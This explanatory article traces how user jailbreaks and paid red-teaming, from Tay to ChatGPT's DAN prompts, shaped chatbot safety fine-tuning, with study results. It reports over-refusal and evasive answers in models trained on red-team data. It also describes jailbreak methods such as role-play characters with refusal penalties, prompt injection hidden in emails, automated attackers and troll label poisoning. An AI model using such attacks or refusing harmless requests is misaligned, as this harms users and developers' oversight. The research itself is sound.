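# How adversarial user attacks on deployed chatbots have shaped safety fine-tuning

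## Safety fine-tuning, jailbreaks and the evidence that links them

Safety fine-tuning is the part of a chatbot's training that teaches it which requests to refuse, which to answer in part and which to answer in full. It follows pre-training, the first stage, in which the model learns from huge amounts of text. A jailbreak is a prompt or conversation that a user writes to make the chatbot break its safety rules.

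Users have attacked public chatbots since at least 2016, when Microsoft put a bot called Tay on Twitter, and jailbreaks for OpenAI's ChatGPT spread on social media from its release in late 2022. Developers have trained some later models on such attacks. Most companies publish little of their safety data, so much of what outsiders believe about how often developers do this, and with which attacks, is inference that varies widely in quality.

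### How a chatbot learns to refuse

A large language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers set during training. In pre-training, the model reads text and predicts each next token, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce its errors. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports up to 5.9 trillion tokens of pre-training for a family of models whose data and code the Allen Institute for AI has published in full.

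Pretraining produces a model that can continue almost any text, including text its developer doesn't want it to write. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) points out that predicting the next token of a web page is a different goal from following instructions helpfully and safely. The paper describes OpenAI's InstructGPT, and its recipe is still a good guide to the later stages of training.

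OpenAI hired 40 contractors. They wrote example answers for a set of about 13,000 prompts, and the researchers trained the pre-trained model to imitate those answers. This is supervised fine-tuning. The contractors then ranked alternative answers from the models, on a set of about 33,000 prompts, and the researchers used the rankings to train a reward model: a second model that reads a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, higher for answers that the contractors would probably prefer. Last came reinforcement learning. The chatbot wrote its own answers to prompts from a set of about 31,000, the reward model scored them, and an algorithm shifted the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. (Many of the prompts came from customers who had typed them into OpenAI's test interface, where a notice told them that OpenAI might train on their data. So users' text was already part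 of the recipe, attacks or no attacks.)

These steps don't produce refusals until the developer adds harmful requests and decides what a good response to them looks like. If the developer's policy forbids giving instructions for making methamphetamine, for example, the supervised data pairs a request for them with a refusal. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, an OpenAI paper (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025), gives "I'm sorry, but I can't assist with that" as a typical refusal. Training on the pair makes each token of that sentence a little more probable after the request.

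A single training example does very little. A model learns safe behavior from many varied examples, though these can still be a small share of its training data. Ettinger and colleagues count about 90,000 prompts from three safety datasets among the 2.27 million in the supervised data for the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think model, or roughly 4%.

Safety training data also needs harmless requests that look like the harmful ones. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) added short, harmless "Write..." and "Explain..." requests to its training data, often with the sensitive wording left in. Without them, the safety data would have paired short task requests almost only with refusals, and a model could have learned to refuse short requests.

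Reinforcement learning then trains the model on answers it writes itself. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes one version, which samples eight answers to each harmful prompt and discards prompts whose answers are all safe or all unsafe, because the algorithm learns from differences between answers. Suppose that six of eight answers to the methamphetamine request are refusals and two contain instructions. The refusals score higher, so training adjusts the weights to make refusal more likely, and in the next round perhaps seven of the eight answers are refusals. After enough rounds over enough requests, the model refuses this request almost every time, along with many others that it never saw in training. By then the refusal comes from a tendency in the weights, not from a list of banned topics in the software.

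What sort of habit forms depends on the reward. For GPT-5, Yuan and colleagues scored each response for safety and for helpfulness, both between 0 and 1, and multiplied the two:

reward = helpfulness × safety

With invented scores, full instructions for the drug might get 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, giving a reward of 0. A curt refusal is perfectly safe but not very helpful, so it might earn 0.2. A refusal that gives a reason and suggests where to get help with addiction might earn 0.6, so training would move the model towards that response. A reward based only on whether the model refused would score both refusals the same.

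### Jailbreaks, red-teaming and prompt injection

A model's trained tendency to refuse is most reliable for requests that resemble its training data, so attackers change the request. In a jailbreak attack, as *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) defines it, the attacker takes a prompt P that requests something the model has been trained to avoid and submits a modified prompt P′ to try to get an on-topic response to P. The best-known modifications put the request inside a role-play in which the chatbot speaks as a character without rules. Wei and colleagues sort the outcomes into refusals, on-topic responses and unclear cases, such as when the model misinterprets the disguised request.

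Ordinary users write jailbreaks without being asked, out of curiosity, for sport or to misuse the model. Red-teaming means attacking a model to find its failures, by invitation or for pay. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, calls it a "structured testing effort", often with adversarial methods. The prompts can be identical, but a red team hands its results to the developer, who has to find users' jailbreaks in chat logs or on public forums. This distinction matters a good deal when tracing the origin of training data, and developers' descriptions of their data often leave it unclear.

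Prompt injection is different from jailbreaking, but people confuse the terms so often that Simon Willison, the programmer who popularised "prompt injection", published a post in March 2024 titled "Prompt injection and jailbreaking are not the same thing" (Willison, 2024). A deployed chatbot usually works under a system prompt, which contains instructions that the developer places before the conversation. The model receives those instructions, the user's words and any web page or email it has to read as one stream of text. A prompt injection exploits this by using lower-ranked text intended to override higher-ranked instructions.

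A user can type a prompt injection directly, or an attacker can place it in a document that the model reads. In the second case, as NIST notes, the attacker is a third party and the user is often the victim. Prompt injection overlaps with jailbreaking when a user types text that overrides the system prompt to get forbidden output. But a hidden line in an email that makes an assistant forward private messages need not involve anything that safety fine-tuning forbids.

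### Attack success rate and over-refusal

Attack success rate is the share of attacks, or of harmful goals, for which a model gives the forbidden output. Over-refusal is refusing a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. *aiXamine* (2025), which describes a system for testing models, gives the example of a user who asks how to "kill" a Python process, meaning to stop a program.

Imagine two models. Each receives 100 harmful requests wrapped in jailbreaks, and 100 harmless requests that contain alarming words.

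| | Model A | Model B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful requests that got the forbidden answer | 20 of 100 | 4 of 100 |
| Attack success rate | 20% | 4% |
| Harmless requests refused | 3 of 100 | 30 of 100 |
| Over-refusal rate | 3% | 30% |

On attack success alone, Model B looks five times safer, but it also refuses nearly a third of harmless requests. A model that refused everything would beat both models, with an attack success rate of 0%. A drop in attack success therefore means little without the refusal rate on harmless requests. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) measured both. XSTest, a public set of 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts, also tests both kinds of request. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) uses XSTest and cautions that a response that does not refuse has not necessarily complied, since it may be useless or off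 topic.

Attack success rates from different studies are often not comparable. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, show how much the rate depends on the number of tries. If an attack on a given request works with probability p, the chance that it works at least once in K independent tries is 1 − (1 − p)^K. If each try has a 4% chance of working, the success rate against the same model is 4% with one try per request and about 87% with 50. In one published comparison that they examined, a new attack method scored 0.89 and an older one 0.31, but the new method had 392 tries per request and the older one had a single try. They also gave plain harmful requests, with no jailbreak, to a small Llama 2 chat model from Meta. With 50 samples per request and a high randomness setting, 83% of the requests succeeded.

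Another weak point is that most studies use a model to judge whether an attack worked. In an example by Chouldechova and colleagues, attacks succeed half the time against each of two systems, and the judge is 80% accurate on both. The measured success rates are nevertheless 60% and 46%, because the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on the two systems. The test prompts can also be flawed, since some that are labelled as harmful are not. One widely used set included a request for tips on using adult dating apps.

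### Four kinds of evidence

Claims that an attack changed a model's training usually rest on one of four kinds of evidence. From strongest to weakest, these are disclosure, controlled experiment, use of the attack as a test, and timing.

Disclosure means that the developer says attack data went into training. Anyone can check the statement if the training data is public. For example, Ettinger and colleagues list 41,100 prompts from WildJailbreak, a dataset built with the help of real users' jailbreaks, in the public supervised data for their 7-billion-parameter model. Outsiders can't check the statement if a company keeps its data private, and it is often a single sentence that names no attack. Even full disclosure doesn't show how much difference the data made.

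Researchers can answer that question with a controlled experiment. They train the same starting model with and without the attacks, keep everything else equal, and compare the results, preferably on attacks kept out of the training data. *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024), which introduced WildJailbreak, fine-tuned one model on several safety datasets in this way.

Companies can run the same design internally. Yuan and colleagues trained two variants of an OpenAI model that differed only in the method of safety training, and presented them beside a comparison of two released products, o3 and GPT-5. The matched pair is the cleaner test of the method because the products also differ in architecture, data and general ability. The pair isolates a training method rather than a set of attacks, but the same reasoning applies to attacks. This evidence is weak on the historical question because an experiment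 can show what the attacks can do to a model, but not whether a company used them on its product.

Developers are sometimes known to have used attacks only for testing. Yuan and colleagues evaluated their models on about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT users. Ettinger and colleagues tested Olmo 3 on "Do Anything Now" prompts, a family of role-play jailbreaks, and filtered out training data that overlapped with their tests. The Olmo 3 paper thus reports training on one set of user attacks and testing on another, which is a reason to consider each attack separately. Test use is still some evidence of influence. If a team tries several training mixes and keeps the one that scores best, the test has shaped the model even if no test prompts were in the training data. But outsiders can rarely measure this indirect influence.

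The most common evidence that jailbreaks shaped safety fine-tuning is that an attack worked and later stopped working, but this is also the weakest evidence. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, found that GPT-4 answered 78% of sensitive questions under one role-play attack in March 2023 and 31% in June. They also called the timing and manner of OpenAI's updates "opaque". *Robustness Over Time* (2023), a study of successive GPT versions, treats a later improvement in GPT-4o as the expected result of OpenAI optimising against jailbreaks, but its only basis for this is that jailbreaks had become a prominent topic. The same study found that a November 2023 version of GPT-3.5 resisted jailbreaks well and that the next version resisted them less well, which counts against the idea that OpenAI steadily retrained its models to resist them.

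In *Do Anything Now* (2023), researchers collected jailbreaks from forums and chat servers and tested them on three dated versions of GPT-3.5. The average success rate of the main groups of jailbreaks was 0.671 on the June 2023 version and 0.103 on the November version. Direct requests without a jailbreak succeeded as often as before, at about 0.41. When the researchers put "what is the result of 1 + 1" inside jailbreaks that no longer worked, the November version refused that too, so the jailbreak text was triggering the refusals regardless of the request. The researchers suspected an undisclosed safeguard. They may well be right, but fine-tuning on those same jailbreaks, each paired with a refusal, could plausibly produce the same pattern.

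Several different repairs can look identical to an outsider, who sees only the prompt and the refusal. NIST's catalogue of defences includes most of them. The developer may have retrained the model, or added a line to the system prompt, which takes minutes. It may have put a filter in front of the model, a separate program that recognises the attack and returns a stock refusal while the weights stay the same. Or it may have banned the accounts that used the attack, so that reports of success stop even though the attack still works for anyone with a new account. Direct testing, as in *Do Anything Now*, rules out the ban but does not distinguish a filter from retraining. With an open-weight model, which anybody can download, a tester can run the weights with no filter or hidden system prompt, but ChatGPT's users cannot do this.

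Even a proven change in the weights would not show that a developer had trained against an attack, because a new model can resist an old attack by luck. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) used 75 public models for its main comparison, three for each of 25 collections of pre-training data. The three differed only in the random seed that sets their starting weights and the order of their data. Each model went through the same safety fine-tuning twice, with the examples in a different order. The most effective of 91 jailbreak templates stayed the same in 67% of comparisons after a repeat of the fine-tuning, but in only 27% after a change of pre-training seed. These models have at most a billion parameters, far fewer than a commercial chatbot, and the effect may be weaker at larger sizes. If it holds there, a popular jailbreak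 could become much less effective when a company switches to a freshly pre-trained model, even if the company never trained against it.

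## Hostile users and the first adversarial training data, 2016 to 2022

### Tay

Microsoft put its chatbot Tay on Twitter on 23 March 2016 and withdrew it about 16 hours later, after it had tweeted more than 96,000 times. Tay imitated the speech of a 19-year-old American, replied to people who tweeted at it, and learned from those exchanges. Some users began sending it racist and sexist messages, and Tay was soon posting similar ones. Its few protections, such as canned answers on certain sensitive news stories, covered very little.

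Tay posted many of its worst tweets because users told it to repeat a phrase, and it did. It wrote others without being told what to say, as when a user asked whether the Holocaust had happened and Tay answered that it was made up. eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants* also reports that Tay began by parroting users and went on to generate offensive conversations of its own. Outsiders still don't know whether the repeating was a built-in feature or something Tay had learned, so they can't separate what users taught the bot from what it would have said to anyone who provoked it.

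These are different weaknesses. A bot that says awful things when goaded needs better training, but if it learns from its users, its training data also needs some protection because hostile users can add to it. Facebook's researchers worked on goading first and returned to the problem of learning from users in 2022.

A Microsoft spokesperson told eWeek that Tay's behaviour resulted from "a coordinated effort by some users". Vanian (2016), in *Microsoft Says It’s Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot*, reported that Peter Lee, the company's head of research, apologised two days after the launch. Lee wrote that Tay would return only when Microsoft could better anticipate malicious intent. It never did, apart from a brief accidental reappearance on 30 March, and in December Microsoft released a successor called Zo. The company does not seem to have published the attacks on Tay or said that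 it trained Zo on them, so any effect on training is a guess.

Better evidence of Tay's influence comes from Facebook, a rival of Microsoft. *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety* (Dinan, Humeau and colleagues, 2019), a paper mostly from Facebook AI Research, cites Tay in its opening paragraph as a system that its developers shut down because of adversarial attacks. *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2020) takes up a 2017 argument by Miller, Wolf and Grodzinsky that developers of bots like Tay should expect attacks and plan for them, and concludes from what happened to Tay that any model facing users has to withstand attack. The published conference version, *Bot-Adversarial Dialogue for Safe Conversational Agents* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2021), repeats the 2017 argument.

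Tay is a documented motive for this work, but Facebook's researchers paid people to attack new systems rather than training on the messages users had sent to Tay.

### Retraining a classifier on the attacks that beat it

Dinan and colleagues worked on a classifier, a model that labels a message as offensive or safe. Developers can use one to screen users' messages or the chatbot's replies. Classifiers of the time detected ordinary insults well but often missed messages written to evade them. To address this, the researchers adapted an exercise from secure programming in which one side builds a system, another breaks it, and the builders then fix what broke.

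The researchers built the first classifier by fine-tuning BERT, a pre-trained language model, on about 115,000 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages, roughly a tenth of which were offensive. They then asked crowdworkers, who do small online tasks for pay, to write messages that the workers considered offensive but that the classifier would label safe. A worker could earn up to five points in a round and had two tries at each point. The researchers retrained the classifier on the successful attacks and the Wikipedia comments, then asked the workers to attack the new version.

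In round one the workers scored an average of 4.56 points out of 5. They scored 2.56 in round two, after the classifier had trained on attacks from round one, and 1.6 in round three, after it had been retrained again. The share of submitted messages that got through fell from 74% to 18%. A rule change in round two explains very little of the drop. From then on a message had to fool the original classifier as well as the latest one, but fewer than 1% of messages fooled the latest classifier and failed against the original.

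Attackers also used less profanity when they had a classifier to beat. When the researchers asked for offensive messages without a classifier, 18.2% contained profanity, compared with 2.6% of successful attacks in round one and 1.2% in round three. Attackers used "not" more often, since negation confused the classifier, and turned to figures of speech and insults that require some knowledge of the world to understand. A classifier that has mostly learned to recognize offensive words can't catch these attacks.

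To check whether any extra data would have helped, the researchers also trained classifiers on offensive messages that workers had written without a classifier to fool. Each collection contained 3,000 messages, of which 2,400 were used for training. The scores below are F1 scores for the offensive class, out of 100. F1 combines the share of offensive messages that the classifier catches with the share of messages it flags that are offensive.

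| Test messages | Original classifier | Retrained on ordinary offensive messages | Retrained on successful attacks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wikipedia comments | 83.3 | 82.1 | 78.0 |
| Ordinary offensive messages | 68.1 | 88.0 | 83.7 |
| Attacks from all three rounds | 0.0 | 41.8 | 67.6 |

(The zero is there by construction: a message entered the attack collection only if it had fooled the original classifier.)

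This is a fairly clean controlled experiment. With the same amount of new data, training on attacks was much more effective against held-out attacks than training on ordinary insults. The gap was widest on the round-three attacks, where training on attacks scored 59.9 and training on ordinary insults scored 13.7.

The attack-trained classifier flagged more harmless Wikipedia comments than the original did (top row), which is a classifier's equivalent of over-refusal. It caught slightly more of the offensive comments, 86% against 82%, but only 71% of the comments it flagged were offensive, down from 85%.

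The held-out attacks were also of the same general type as the training attacks, all single messages. Dinan and colleagues then showed workers part of a conversation and asked them to write an offensive next line. The average score went back up to 2.89, even though the workers now faced the classifier trained on all three rounds. In one example, a speaker mentions working at a gas station, and the worker replies that they dream of not working in one, which is offensive only in context.

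The researchers collected 3,000 of these attacks as well and trained on 2,400 of them. Their best model scored 66.4 with the preceding conversation as input and 59.0 without it. Retraining had worked against the kind of attack in the training data, but a modest change to the attackers' rules restored much of their advantage.

### Attacks on live bots

People who attack a chatbot usually want to change what it says, and getting an insult past a filter is at most a step towards that. Xu and colleagues therefore had crowdworkers attack chatbots directly, a method they called Bot-Adversarial Dialogue. Their baseline was BlenderBot, a Facebook chatbot with 2.7 billion parameters trained mostly on Reddit conversations. The workers also talked to a range of other bots.

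Each conversation ran to 14 turns. The worker tried to goad the bot into an unsafe reply while keeping the conversation natural. The worker also marked each reply as safe or unsafe and guessed what share of the population would object to it. Three other people then checked the labels. The researchers collected 5,784 conversations containing 78,874 messages. About 40% of the messages were offensive, and the bots wrote a third of those.

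When the researchers told workers to ask open questions about sensitive topics instead of using obvious profanity, the workers' messages became less offensive and the bots' replies became more offensive. Workers also improved with practice, both within and between conversations, presumably because they were learning each bot's weaknesses.

One of the two defences Xu and colleagues tested was a system-level safeguard, a classifier that checks the user's message and the bot's draft reply. If it flags either as unsafe, the system changes the subject to a topic picked at random from a list of 1,087 safe ones.

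The other defence, "baked-in" safety, changes the bot's weights. A classifier checks the training conversations, and wherever it flags the last message or the reply, the researchers replace the reply with a change of subject. They then train the bot on the edited conversations in the usual way. In one training example, somebody calls a man ugly, and the original reply is "So are you!" The edited reply suggests talking about paddleboarding. This method resembles later safety fine-tuning, except that the bot learns to change the subject where a later chatbot would refuse.

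If offensive conversations are deleted from the training data, a bot doesn't learn how to answer hostility, and bots of this kind often copy what the user has just written. In a comparison on smaller models, a classifier flagged 6.8% of replies from a bot trained on cleaned data and 0.2% from a bot with baked-in safety.

For the main test, the researchers held back 180 attack conversations and had people judge each system's next reply.

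| System | Safe replies under attack |
| --- | --- |
| BlenderBot without safety measures | 55.0% |
| GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019 | 59.4% |
| BlenderBot with baked-in safety | 78.3% |
| BlenderBot with a filter trained without the new attacks | up to 83.9% |
| BlenderBot with a filter trained on the new attacks | 94.4% |

Neither the baked-in bot nor the best filter made the conversation significantly less engaging. But a 94.4% safety rate still means ten unsafe replies in 180 conversations, and Xu and colleagues ask whether that is good enough to deploy.

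The table also shows that the attacks on live bots improved the filter, while the bot's own training relied on older data. This is easy to miss because the paper presents the dataset and the baked-in method side by side. According to the paper, the classifiers that produced the baked-in model reached at most 83.9% when the researchers used them as filters. The classifier trained on the new attacks reached 94.4%, so it was evidently not one of them.

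Training on the attacks clearly improved the filter. On test messages from the new conversations, the classifier trained on such conversations had an F1 score of 80.8, compared with 61.5 for the best classifier trained without them. Part of that gap arises because only the first classifier had seen conversations collected in this way. When the researchers cut the training conversations down to single messages, the score was still 78.3, which suggests that the hostile intent behind the messages mattered more than the surrounding dialogue.

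### Anthropic's red team

The AI company Anthropic collected a much larger set of attacks. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes 38,961 attacks by 324 crowdworkers in the United States. Anthropic released the data to other researchers. The instructions asked workers to "make the AI behave badly" in open-ended conversation. At every turn, the worker saw two replies and picked the more harmful one. This gave the worker two chances per turn to find a failure, and it gave the researchers pairs of replies labeled to show which was worse. About 50 of the workers produced roughly 80% of the attacks.

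The workers did not know which of four types of model they were attacking. The first was a plain language model with one sample conversation in its prompt to show it how to behave like an assistant. The second, called a prompted model, had 14 sample conversations in its prompt in which an assistant was helpful, honest and harmless. The third used rejection sampling: it wrote 16 replies and showed the worker only the two that a separate scoring model rated least harmful. The fourth was trained by reinforcement learning to earn high scores from the same kind of scoring model. Each type came in sizes of 2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters.

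Ganguli and colleagues report that the models trained by reinforcement learning became harder to attack as they grew, while size made little difference to the other types. The scoring model's harmlessness scores support this finding, but the attackers' ratings of their own success, on a scale from 0 to 4, show no clear trend with size for any type of model.

The researchers trained the reinforcement-learning models specifically to raise the harmlessness score, as they acknowledge in a footnote, so a good score partly reflects training on the measure itself. The attackers' ratings don't have this problem, but they are noisy. When three other people reviewed 1,000 of the conversations, agreement on how well the attacks had worked was only 0.32, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The evidence that larger models gained more from this training is therefore weaker than the paper's summary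 suggests.

Adding the 14 sample conversations made almost no difference to attackers' success on either measure, although earlier tests with fixed prompts had found that it reduced toxic output. Rejection sampling made the models hardest to attack on both measures, though the researchers thought these models were often harmless because they were evasive.

Almost 39,000 attempts by paid workers still left large gaps. No worker asked for malicious code, even though the models had been trained partly on code. Some workers padded their output by reusing a template that asked for an insult starting with a given letter. Role-play was a more important gap. Anthropic's staff found in informal testing that the reinforcement-learning model would agree to play a malevolent character and then produce offensive text in that role, but the released data contains no such attacks. Role-play soon became users'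 best-known way to jailbreak ChatGPT.

### How the attacks became a reward

Anthropic trained on its red-team data and published its method. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, started with 42,000 comparisons from red-teaming and 44,000 from ordinary conversations in which workers chose the more helpful reply. This was unusual at the time, and they note that OpenAI's work on InstructGPT had included no training for harmlessness.

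They used the comparisons to train a reward model, which they call a preference model. In a red-team conversation the worker has picked the more harmful reply, so the training treats the other one as better. The model learns to give each reply a score r such that the difference between two scores predicts which one people would prefer:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

Suppose reply A declines to help plan a robbery and scores 2, while reply B offers a plan and scores 0. The formula gives a probability of about 88% that people would prefer A. If the scores were equal, it would give 50%.

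The prompts for the reinforcement-learning stage included those written by the crowdworkers, some of which were attacks, and another 369,000 that a language model wrote in imitation of human prompts. Training therefore used the attacks twice, in the comparisons that determined the reward and as prompts for the assistant to answer.

Bai and colleagues found that a model trained only to be helpful was far easier to red-team than one trained to be both helpful and harmless. This is strong evidence by the standards of this field, because the developer disclosed the training, released the attacks, and compared models with and without the harmlessness data. But the attackers were paid workers and the models were research models, so the comparison doesn't show that attacks by the public had changed a commercial product.

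As a side effect of the training, many of the models at an earlier stage of the project overreacted in the same way to anything remotely sensitive. For example, if a user expressed the slightest displeasure, the assistant recommended therapy or other professional help.

Bai and colleagues trace this to how they collected the data. Workers always picked the more harmful reply and the conversation continued from there, so each exchange became more harmful. The comparisons therefore contained many examples of bad behaviour but very few excellent answers to harmful requests, especially after the first turn. A flat "I can't answer that" earned a very good score and was easy to learn, since the assistant only had to recognise that a request was harmful. Helpfulness is harder to learn, so the models over-optimised for harmlessness while they still had a lot to learn about being useful.

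The researchers partly solved the problem by using a larger share of helpfulness prompts in reinforcement learning. They also recommended that others have workers choose the best reply, so that a model could learn to be what they called a "hostage negotiator", which explains what is wrong with a request and perhaps talks the user out of it.

Eight months later, *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) gave a slightly different explanation: crowdworkers had rewarded evasive responses to harmful inputs. The two explanations are compatible, because a worker who marks a harmful reply as worse than an evasive one in effect rewards evasion.

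The new method reused red-team prompts from the earlier work but replaced the judgements with a model's criticism of its own answers. The researchers gave the prompts to a model trained only to be helpful, which usually produced something harmful. They then told the model to criticise its answer according to a written principle and revise it. In the paper's example, the model first names an app for getting into a neighbour's wifi, then revises its answer to say that doing so would invade the neighbour's privacy and might be illegal. The researchers fine-tuned a pre-trained model on the revised answers.

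For reinforcement learning, a model picked which of two answers better followed the principles. Its choices replaced human labels for harmlessness, but humans still labeled answers for helpfulness.

Crowdworkers preferred the resulting assistant to the ones trained on human harmlessness labels. The comparison somewhat favored the new method, because Anthropic had told the workers to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless answers, which the method was designed to produce. The instruction also reflects what Anthropic had learned from its first attempt. Training on the same attacks can make a model either evasive or willing to explain its refusals, depending on which answers are rewarded.

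### Named rules and machine-written attacks

Anthropic did not define "harmful" for its red team and relied on each worker's judgement. When DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, trained its chatbot Sparrow, it instead had raters try to make the chatbot break specific rules (Glaese, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022, *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*).

The difference affects what a developer can learn from a successful attack. If a worker marks one reply as more harmful than another, the developer has to guess what was wrong with it. When a rater sets out to break a given rule and succeeds, the developer knows which rule failed and can collect more attacks on it. But a list of rules directs attackers towards problems its writers have already thought of. In Ganguli and colleagues' data, reviewers who sorted attacks into 20 topics often chose "Other", and the researchers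 concluded that a fixed list was unlikely to cover everything.

Human attackers are also slow and expensive. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) had a language model write the attacks instead. According to Ganguli and colleagues, the method started from the Bot-Adversarial Dialogue conversations, so attacks typed by Facebook's crowdworkers helped produce automated ones elsewhere. The generated attacks revealed which groups of people the target chatbot discussed offensively, and got it to leak personal information and private training data.

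Perez and colleagues also trained attacking models by reinforcement learning. The attacker writes a question, the target replies, and a classifier judges the reply. The attacker gets a higher reward for worse replies, so it gradually learns to ask questions that produce them. It could also settle on one successful question and repeat it with small changes, so the researchers added a penalty that keeps its writing close to that of the model it started from, which helps preserve some variety.

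This method is limited by the classifier, because the attacker gets no reward for eliciting a harmful reply that the classifier fails to recognise. But it removes the need to pay a person for every attempt, and developers trained attackers of this kind on a much larger scale in 2025 and 2026.

### Learning from users when some are trolls

A public chatbot can gather far more conversations than any paid team, and the people who attack it have their own reasons. Training on those conversations reintroduces the problem Microsoft had with Tay. Meta, formerly Facebook, faced this problem in August 2022 when it released BlenderBot 3, a public chatbot it intended to improve using people's conversations and feedback.

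User feedback is useful only if most of it is honest. If users can rate a chatbot's replies, an honest user will mark an offensive reply as unacceptable, which gives the developer a training example, but a troll will mark it as acceptable. If the developer trusts the troll's rating, the next version learns to give similar replies.

*Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* (2022) measured how much damage trolls can do to a safety classifier. When all the data labellers were helpers, the trained classifier misclassified 4% of test messages. When half were trolls who gave wrong labels, the error rate rose to 31%. Removing everything the trolls had contributed lowered it to 8%. The rate stayed above 4% because the classifier then had less data to learn from.

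Trolls can also lie selectively. When they mislabelled only unsafe messages, the error rate was 21%, and when they mislabelled only safe ones, it was 22%. Despite the similar error rates, a chatbot using the first classifier would let abuse through, while one using the second would interrupt harmless conversations. "Gaslight" trolls submitted unsafe messages designed to be hard to recognise and always labelled them safe, which also produced a 21% error rate. Lazy trolls, who labelled at random, gave wrong labels half as often as the standard trolls, since a random label is often right.

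The fall from 31% to 8% is the most that a method for finding trolls could achieve in this setting, because the researchers already knew who the trolls were. A developer has to infer who they are from their behaviour. One wrong label could be an honest mistake or a difference of opinion about what is offensive, but a user whose labels contradict other people's dozens of times is easier to identify. This is a good reason to judge users by their whole record instead of checking each label separately.

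Even then, the developer has to be careful about whom to exclude. Some users try hard to make a bot misbehave and then report honestly that it did. They do for free what Facebook and Anthropic had paid crowdworkers to do. A filter that removed every hostile conversation would discard these users' attacks along with the trolls' false labels.

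## ChatGPT's jailbreaks and OpenAI's response, 2022 to 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 as a "research preview". In the launch post, OpenAI warned that the model would sometimes respond to harmful instructions, and that its Moderation API, a classifier that warns about or blocks some unsafe content, would miss some cases and wrongly flag others. OpenAI asked users for feedback to help fix these problems.

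OpenAI's staff and some outside groups tried to break ChatGPT before its release. For *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built* (MIT Technology Review), Heaven (2023) interviewed four of the people responsible for ChatGPT. One of them, Sandhini Agarwal, who worked on policy, said the testers found unwanted outputs, but GPT-3.5, the model underneath ChatGPT, already produced the same ones and had been available to software developers for months. The release therefore seemed an acceptable risk.

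Within days of ChatGPT's release, screenshots of its answers filled the Twitter feed of John Schulman, one of OpenAI's founders. Users had got it to write malware that steals credit card numbers, and songs about God's love for rapist priests. Many of the worst examples came from jailbreaks. In the most famous type, "Do Anything Now" (DAN), the user tells ChatGPT to play a character who has broken free of OpenAI's rules. In some versions, the character loses points for every refusal. Wei and colleagues attribute the success of such prompts partly to a conflict between a model's capabilities and its safety goals.

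### Who wrote the jailbreaks, and how well they worked

*Do Anything Now* draws on 15,140 prompts that people shared between December 2022 and December 2023, collected from three Reddit forums, six Discord servers, three prompt-sharing websites and two open datasets. Users of those platforms had marked 1,405 of the prompts, about 9%, as jailbreaks.

Of the 803 accounts that posted a jailbreak, 632 did so only once, but 28 kept posting for more than 100 days. The busiest account, on Discord, refined and shared 36 jailbreaks over 250 days and moved on to GPT-4 and Google's Bard when those appeared.

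The researchers grouped the jailbreaks by similarity of wording, which gave 131 groups. The 11 groups with nine or more prompts lasted 208 days on average, compared with 42 days for the rest. The original DAN group first appeared on Reddit on 8 January 2023, reached other forums and Discord about a month later, and gained its last new variant on 11 October. The researchers suggest that OpenAI's patches may have ended it. Another group lasted 280 days by combining several tricks in one long prompt, such as role-play and a claim that the user had switched on a special mode.

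People may keep posting new variants of a jailbreak because the old ones have stopped working, so a jailbreak's long circulation doesn't prove that it kept working.

To measure how well the jailbreaks worked, the researchers had GPT-4 write 30 questions on each of 13 subjects that OpenAI's usage policy restricted. They put every question inside each of 55 jailbreaks, five from each of the larger groups, and tried each combination five times. The March 2023 version of GPT-3.5 answered 41.0% of the questions when asked directly and 68.5% inside a jailbreak. The most effective jailbreak succeeded 99.8% of the time.

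The average understates how powerful jailbreaks were. The model answered 97% of direct questions about political lobbying, so jailbreaks could add little there. On fraud, jailbreaks raised the share of questions it answered from 0.7% to 63.2%.

### What OpenAI's staff said about retraining

By March 2023 OpenAI had updated ChatGPT several times. Heaven reported that OpenAI's researchers were using adversarial training against jailbreaks. They had one chatbot attack another, much as Perez, Huang and colleagues had done in a method published in 2022. They then added the successful attacks to ChatGPT's training data in the hope that it would learn to ignore them.

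Willison (2023) quoted this passage from the article two days later. On its own, the passage describes attacks written by machines, and readers could easily conclude that users' prompts played no part in the training.

In the same article, Agarwal said that in the weeks after launch, the team had gone through the worst examples people had found and discussed how to fix each one. "When we find jailbreaks, we add them to our training and testing data," Agarwal said. Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's alignment team, said some examples had gone viral on Twitter and others came from people who contacted the company quietly.

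This is good evidence that attacks by the public entered the training data of a commercial chatbot. It comes from a named member of staff and is more direct than anything Microsoft disclosed about Tay. But Agarwal didn't say how many jailbreaks the team had added, whether it used them word for word or wrote new examples based on them, or how it divided them between training and testing (OpenAI has since tested models on prompts from ChatGPT users). It's also unclear from the article whether the attacking chatbot started from users' prompts.

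Nobody gave a figure for the effect. Leike was "very optimistic" that targeted adversarial training could make jailbreaking a lot more difficult, but wasn't sure the problem would ever go away entirely. Agarwal described the data as feeding into "a future model", so the process also had a built-in delay.

### Bing limits its conversations

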